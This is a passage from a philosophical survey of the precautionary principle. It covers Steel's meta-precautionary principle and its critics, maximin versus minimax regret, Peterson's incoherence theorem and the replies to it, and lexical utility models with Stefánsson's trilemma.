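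Steel himself makes the charge of triviality against Stephen Gardiner, another defender of precaution. In Steel's account, Gardiner's core principle recommends a precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe at minimal cost, and any alternative may lead to one. Critics can accept this principle and reply that real environmental decisions involve hard trade-offs. Steel's own climate case is less open to this reply, because a carbon tax that takes at least 1% of world output would cost more than a trillion dollars a year, and people disagree about paying it.

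### The record of past delays

Steel appeals to history to show that the meta-precautionary principle is needed as well as non-trivial. He argues that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems, such as asbestos, only after long and harmful delays, but have rarely rushed into unnecessary regulation that did serious harm, so policy needs a corrective. According to Boyer, Steel examines cases of excessive precaution in detail and finds that they have been rare or not very harmful.

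This is probably the best evidence available for a general rule, but it may be somewhat lopsided. Doctors can count deaths from asbestos much more easily than deaths that occurred because somebody abandoned a useful drug after an overcautious regulator asked for another trial.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, raises a more basic problem. It is uncertain whether a precautionary principle would have improved the record, so an argument from past mistakes seems to presuppose that precaution works. Munthe adds that Steel needs an ethical theory to explain why the delays were errors that call for correction. This second point seems less damaging, because most ethical theories would count thousands of avoidable deaths as a mistake, and a legislator can act on that without choosing among those theories. The choice of theory matters more when the costs and benefits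 are more evenly balanced.

Boyer objects that Steel applies the principle more widely than the history supports. The historical cases support a version that covers catastrophes, accepts a plausible mechanism as evidence, and applies to public policy on health and the environment. Steel refuses to limit the harm condition to catastrophe or to fix a standard of evidence, and he also discusses preemptive war and the personal decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer seems right. A record of slow environmental regulation supports a carbon tax much better than it supports any conclusion about the Iraq war, since governments may have started too many wars out of caution rather than too few.

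### Holm's objection to "cost-effective"

Holm objects instead to the Rio text's restriction to cost-effective measures. He asks how anyone can know that a measure is cost-effective when there is enough uncertainty for the principle to apply, and concludes that even this version is incoherent. The objection would also affect Steel's efficiency requirement, which also involves comparing costs.

Whether uncertainty prevents people from judging cost-effectiveness depends on what they are uncertain about. A measure is cost-effective, in the usual sense, if it reaches a given target more cheaply than the alternatives. Economists can compare the costs of cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide by taxing fuel and by subsidising trains, even if nobody knows exactly how much damage the tonne would do. For climate change, then, most of the uncertainty does not affect the comparison that Rio requires.

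Holm's objection is stronger when nobody knows the cause of the harm. If bees are dying and the reason might be an insecticide, a parasite or the loss of wild flowers, no one can say which measure would save the most bees for the money. Steel partly anticipates this difficulty by holding that comparisons of efficiency must not become grounds for continual delay. A ministry could therefore act on a rough comparison and revise it later, but the rule doesn't help it decide whether to start with the insecticide or the parasite.

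### How much the procedure settles

Munthe calls the book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution to date, but he doubts that proportionality helps people choose a version. Consistency and efficiency are both tests of remedies. Countless combinations of harm and knowledge conditions allow some remedy to pass both tests, and these combinations differ greatly in how much people would have to give up for precaution.

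Steel's second step answers part of this criticism, because it selects a knowledge condition once the harm condition and the candidate remedies are in place. However, the procedure does not select the safety target. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would call for a very different tax than limiting it to 3°C, and both targets might give consistent versions of the principle. Boyer similarly warns that Steel's proposal is not a rule people could apply without value judgments.

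Always taking the least demanding consistent knowledge condition may also be a problem. Hopster discusses the fear that 5G telephone networks cause serious illness, which has no credible scientific basis. Suppose the knowledge condition requires only that a fair number of people believe in the danger. Many people believe that 5G is dangerous and hardly anyone believes that doing without it would be catastrophic, so this version might consistently recommend a ban. It is also less demanding than a version that requires a plausible mechanism. Proportionality in the ordinary sense would rule out such a ban, but it isn't obvious that consistency and efficiency do.

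Hopster avoids this result by adding a minimum standard of evidence. Threats that meet this standard are then subject to a rule Hopster calls inverse linkage, which allows weaker evidence for greater harms. Steel rejects a fixed threshold as an answer to the charge of incoherence, but his procedure still seems to need one to exclude baseless fears.

### Manson's objections

Manson worries that terms such as "catastrophe" and "irreversible" are too vague for the way Steel uses them. The climate case depends on classifying the effects of warming as catastrophic and the effects of the tax as not catastrophic. Manson accepts that most people would agree with both classifications, but he asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, and how anyone could compare the two. He also notes that Steel seems to use "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to repair,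 without saying how long.

The first complaint affects the consistency test. Hopster cites Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's definition of catastrophes as outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely. By this definition, a loss of 3.5% of world output need not be catastrophic if rich countries bear it, but it could be if the tax made fuel and fertiliser unaffordable for poor farmers. So the total cost of the tax isn't enough to show whether the version is consistent. A government would also have to look at who pays, and perhaps return some of the revenue to the poorest people. This complicates the climate argument but doesn't defeat it.

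Manson's other main objection is that Steel's theory counts the same harm two or three times. Steel wants the principle to guide scientific research as well as the choice of policy. In the case of genetically modified crops, scientists who follow precautionary standards are more likely to report that the crops may be harmful. The government then directs its regulators to use a precautionary rule, and the regulators apply a version written specially for these crops. Manson thinks that building caution into every stage is unfair to the technology.

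Safety margins in toxicology show how this could happen. Toxicologists usually take the exposure that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable exposure for people. If a regulator then treats any exposure above the lower figure as evidence of harm, and bans substances on weak evidence of harm, the same uncertainty has made the rule stricter twice. The regulator could avoid this by finding out what margin the scientists included. The meta-precautionary principle only excludes certain decision rules and adds no weight to a harm, so "triple-counting" is probably an exaggeration.

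It also matters whether regulators examine the remedy as carefully as the activity. Steel criticises risk trade-off analysis, the study of the risks that regulation creates, because its supporters look for the bad side effects of regulation and ignore the good ones. Manson replies that this objection applies to the people who have practised it so far, not to the method. Steel has good reason to accept this reply, because his consistency test works only if somebody looks hard for ways a remedy could do harm.

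### Catastrophe on both sides

The hardest case for the procedure is one where the activity and the remedy both threaten catastrophe and the evidence for both threats is equally good. Suppose that governments have cut emissions too late and are considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Hopster notes that opponents fear this technology could itself do catastrophic harm. Suppose also that each catastrophe has a plausible mechanism and that there is no third option.

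Adjusting the knowledge condition cannot help here because the evidence for the two dangers is equal. If the danger from warming meets a condition, so does the danger from the technology, and the version recommends against its own remedy. Any stricter condition excludes both dangers, so the version no longer applies. In the pesticide example, a ministry could place its threshold between the two probabilities because they differed.

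Governments could instead adjust the harm condition. If warming threatened billions of people and the technology threatened millions, a version that covered only threats to billions could consistently recommend the technology. But governments would have to compare the two catastrophes before choosing that version, and it would exclude the threat to millions.

A milder remedy, such as a small, well-contained experiment, might pass the consistency test. But if no version can recommend more than further study, uncertainty allows warming to continue in the meantime, which is the outcome the meta-precautionary principle was supposed to prevent. Steel's two requirements therefore conflict in this case, because consistency leaves no version that recommends an effective remedy.

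Steel holds that consistency eliminates versions that ban everything. Munthe disagrees, because failing the consistency test shows only that a version cannot justify a particular remedy. The version might still be correct but useless in practice, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Munthe therefore adds a separate requirement that an acceptable version not systematically ban every option. This is a sensible addition, but a version that bans every option only in rare cases like this one would satisfy it, and governments would still not know whether to use the technology. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) later use a formal version of the principle to work out how to distribute resources across several possible catastrophes.

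## Stating the principle as a formal decision rule

A formal decision rule may help in cases like solar radiation management, where Steel's procedure gives governments no recommendation. Such a rule can compare two dangerous options without having to reject both.

### Maximin and the dying lake

In *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, without probabilities.

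The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the lake will survive only with iron acetate. Others think it will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die whatever anyone does. They all agree that iron acetate would harm land animals that drink the water, though this harm would be less serious than the lake's death. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

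| | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, recommends adding iron acetate, because it selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best outcome people could have had, given which scientists are right. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if iron acetate would have saved the lake, while adding it never has a regret of more than 5.

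The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up. Hansson defends maximin because, he argues, taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones. That is a fair account of the word, but what maximin recommends for the lake depends entirely on the opinion of the scientists who think the treatment is useless. If we ruled out their opinion, the worst outcome of adding iron acetate would be −5, and maximin would recommend adding it. Hansson acknowledges that precaution depends on what counts as possible, and that it is hard to find a principled way to exclude remote scenarios.

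Minimax regret would recommend iron acetate with or without the third opinion. But it requires people to measure how bad the outcomes are as well as rank them. If the death of the lake counted as −9, the rule would instead recommend doing nothing, which would have a largest regret of only 4.

Neither rule uses probabilities, even when they are available. Adding iron acetate gains 7 if the first opinion is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it has the higher expected utility whenever that opinion has a probability above 5/12, or about 42%. If ecologists were 90% sure that iron acetate would save the lake, it would be odd to call doing nothing the cautious choice.

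Gardiner's core principle therefore restricts maximin with conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the options it rejects. The outcomes must also be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The lake doesn't seem to qualify, because the minimum that maximin guarantees is a dead lake, which is hardly acceptable. This supports Steel's charge of triviality. Gardiner thinks that the principle also fits climate change and that disagreements about climate policy are really about whether the conditions hold. That may be true, but then the principle doesn't resolve most of the disagreement.

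### Peterson's theorem

Even a much less demanding rule than maximin may conflict with other principles of rational choice. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, restates in plain words a theorem he had published the year before. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the other act.
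- **Dominance:** people should prefer an act that does at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some circumstances.
- **Total order:** people can rank all acts, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Archimedes:** if the nonfatal outcomes of an act get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.

"Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger the principle. In the most refined version of the theorem, the precaution condition applies only if the probability of a fatal outcome is not negligible and one act is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause one. Peterson regards this as the minimum that any supporter of the principle must accept.

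An example adapted from Boyer-Kassem shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that one act has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10, and that losing 10 counts as fatal. A second act has a 15% chance of gaining 10, a 35% chance of gaining 5, a 35% chance of losing 5 and a 15% chance of losing 10. Its gains are smaller on average, but so are its losses. Both acts have an average value of zero, so somebody who accepts the trade-off may be indifferent between them. The precaution condition requires them to prefer the second act, at least if lowering the chance of the fatal outcome by ten percentage points is a large enough difference.

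This problem differs from the contradictions that Manson and Sunstein describe. Here the precautionary rule gives a single clear instruction, but it conflicts with other requirements. Dropping one of the four conditions restores consistency. Peterson drops precaution because he considers the others fundamental to rationality, but he still accepts the principle as a rule about evidence.

Boyer-Kassem would drop the Archimedean condition instead. People who accept the precautionary principle think some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for risking them, and the Archimedean condition assumes the opposite. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, says he can answer each of Boyer-Kassem's objections, but concedes that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has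 Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, replies that supporters of precaution are then inconsistent only with a condition they never accepted. In his view, the theorem clarifies how precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis, and the choice between them depends on how people value different kinds of outcome.

This seems to be a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it commits supporters to a demanding view. If they reject all trade-offs, they must accept that no benefit can justify an appreciable increase in the risk of catastrophe.

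Boyer-Kassem also objects that the theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can make one. For example, few people could have listed ozone depletion among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons. Peterson answers that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows. It requires only that the outcomes have some ranking by likelihood and desirability, which further information might reveal. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihood but not for desirability, since some outcomes may remain incomparable however much people learn.

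*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) shows that the conflict remains even when outcomes are incomparable. Stewart drops dominance and total order and greatly weakens the Archimedean condition. The weaker condition requires only one pair of acts in which the act that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. A rule that always excludes such an act contradicts this condition. The result answers the objection that Peterson assumed too much comparability, but it also supports Boyer-Kassem's diagnosis, because the conflict involves only precaution and the willingness to make trade-offs.

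### The leaking reactor

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can take action X or action Y. Depending on the state of the plant, the team either repairs the leak or dies. The probabilities here are invented:

| State of the plant | Probability | Action X | Action Y |
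|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.35 | Leak repaired | Leak repaired |
| State 2 | 0.25 | Leak repaired | Team dies |
| States 3 to 6 | 0.10 each | Team dies | Leak repaired |

The team has a 40% chance of dying under X and a 25% chance under Y, so caution favours Y. But Peterson's rule recommends X, because it compares the 25% for Y with the 10% for each individual state in which X is fatal. Merging states 3 to 6 into one state with a probability of 40% changes the rule's recommendation to Y.

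Peterson replies that the merged description is better, and that traditional decision theory also contains rules whose recommendations depend on the description. Boyer-Kassem answers that Peterson doesn't explain why the merged description is better. The four states might also differ, for instance because a different device explodes in each, and then it is unclear which states should be merged.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives a reason for merging the states. Many decision theorists distinguish states only by the outcomes they produce, so they count two states as one if each act has the same outcome in both. Stefánsson concedes that this does not help when an act has several different fatal outcomes, and therefore limits Peterson's rule to acts with one fatal outcome each. The reactor case does show that the rule is a poor general statement of precaution,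 but it does not justify dismissing the theorem, because a general principle also has to give acceptable advice in simple cases.

### Small risks that add up

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs, because they don't want to forbid every activity that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of artificial intelligence research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, even when they know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks.

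Steel had objected to Peterson's Archimedean condition for another reason. If people can only sort outcomes into categories such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", nobody can say which benefit would exactly offset a given increase in risk. Stefánsson therefore replaces exact compensation with the weaker condition that some benefit at least makes up for some appreciable increase in risk. Anyone who accepts this condition needs a precautionary rule that ignores small risks. Stefánsson considers two such rules and proves that each has an awkward result.

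The first rule ignores small differences in risk. Suppose it requires a government to prefer the safer option only if the chance of catastrophe differs by at least one percentage point. Policy A has a 1% chance, policy B 1.6% and policy C 2.2%, and each step brings benefits large enough to justify the extra risk. The government prefers B to A and C to B. But C is 1.2 percentage points riskier than A, so the rule requires the government to prefer A to C, which makes its preferences cyclical.

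The second rule ignores any risk below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and two farm chemicals each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing the same catastrophe. A regulator can approve either chemical alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so the rule prohibits approving both, even though the chemicals don't interact. Hansson had noticed the same difficulty with maximin, where "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness".

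Circular preferences seem the more serious fault, since a government that has them can always find an option it prefers to the one it has chosen. The threshold rule gives consistent rankings, but to apply it safely, a regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit. The regulator could instead give each chemical a share of the total permitted risk, but would then have to guess how many applications to expect. Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, disputes the scope of Stefánsson's results with arguments from judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can consistently combine their members' opinions on related questions.

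### Putting catastrophe first

Another response is to use a mathematical model that rules out the trade-offs. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed such a model in 2021, and Steel and Bartha extended it in 2023. It gives each outcome a ranked pair of values, called a lexical utility. The first value is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits.

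For each option, people calculate the expected value of both numbers. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule for choosing between options A and B. People should choose B if

EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

EU₁ is the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign, so the rule selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary benefits only to break a tie. In the earlier pesticide case, if the damage from spraying and the famine both count as catastrophes, the rule selects the ban because its 2% chance of famine is lower than the 5% chance of damage from spraying. It would still select the ban if the chance of famine rose to 4%, and nobody would have to adjust a threshold.

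A ranked pair also works better than treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but kill the patient with probability 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 respectively. If death has infinite disutility, any nonzero chance of it has infinite expected disutility, so the three drugs rank equally. With ranked pairs, the doctor should choose the third drug.

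The model keeps every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking if its chance is small enough and the prize is large enough. Dropping this axiom also removes the Archimedean condition, so Peterson's theorem does not apply to the model. The model also avoids paralysis in ordinary cases, because it ranks dangerous options instead of forbidding them all.

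When several equally bad catastrophes can occur together, Steel and Bartha's version of the rule minimises their expected number. Suppose that one policy has a 10% chance of causing two catastrophes and another has a 15% chance of causing one. The expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.15, so the second policy is better under this rule. For what they call terminal catastrophes, after which nothing else matters, the rule minimises the probability of any catastrophe, so the first policy would be better.

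Few people believe that even the smallest chance of a public health catastrophe outweighs every possible benefit, but Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on practical grounds. When nobody can assign precise probabilities and utilities, a full calculation may be futile, and the lexical rule gives a simple reason for acting. It is often much easier to tell which of two policies makes a catastrophe less likely than to estimate by how much.

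### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that the lexical model has one of three faults: it lets trivial differences have extreme effects, allows cyclical choices, or sometimes leaves people with no permissible option.

To illustrate the first fault with an invented threshold, suppose that a government deciding on a lockdown counts 5,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that staying open would bring at most 4,999, and the government is about to accept this for the sake of the economy. Then an unreliable expert predicts 5,000. Because the expert might be right, no economic gain could now justify staying open under the rule. A defender could say that hospitals have only 4,999 intensive care beds, but then one patient would go without a bed, which is tragic but hardly more important than every possible economic benefit.

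The obvious repair is to make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but this leads to the second fault, a cycle of choices. If each policy in a series adds one patient and a worthwhile economic gain, the government should prefer each policy to the one before it. After enough steps, however, the number of patients is clearly catastrophic, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last.

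The government could avoid some of these steps by saying that, for some neighbouring policies in the series, it is indeterminate which it should choose. If it may then choose either, it can still go round the cycle. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed, which is the third fault.

Stefánsson grants that human extinction may have a sharp boundary, so the problem of counting patients need not arise there, but the same difficulty affects probabilities. Before physicists tested the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but if their arguments justified even a tiny increase in the estimated risk, the lexical rule would have required CERN, which runs the collider, to abandon the experiment. Ignoring risks below a de minimis threshold would help only until another critic's argument raised the estimate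 just above it. If the threshold is vague, a long enough series of critics produces the same cycle or paralysis as before.

Stefánsson considers this second version less troubling, since anyone attracted to lexical priority should expect it. But it may matter more in practice, because nearly every large policy slightly changes the probability of some catastrophe. Exact ties are therefore rare, and ordinary benefits would hardly ever count. The rule would reject a policy worth trillions of dollars because it raised the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 1.001%. Treating such small differences as ties would bring back the circular preferences among policies A, B and C.

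The trilemma does not show that the model gives bad advice in most real decisions. Stefánsson admits that the examples rely on unrealistically exact predictions, and that officials with little time or information may do better with the lexical rule than with its rivals. Steel and Bartha note that models usually leave out some very unlikely events anyway. That is sensible, but the lexical rule does not help people decide which events to leave out.

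Smith, who writes about lexical priority in ethics generally, suggests ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Stefánsson objects that an earlier version of this idea still has a precise boundary, so a tiny difference in abnormality could have the same extreme effect.

Stewart explores the opposite order, with trade-offs first and a more cautious rule second. On this approach, an option is admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one probability estimate that the evidence permits. The cautious rule then chooses among the admissible options. If the evidence about Hansson's lake permits any probability from 30% to 50% that iron acetate is what the lake needs, both options are admissible, and maximin could then select doing nothing. If the evidence puts the probability at 60% or more, only adding iron acetate is admissible, so maximin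 does not affect the choice. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a well-measured risk of catastrophe, which the lexical model was meant to prevent.
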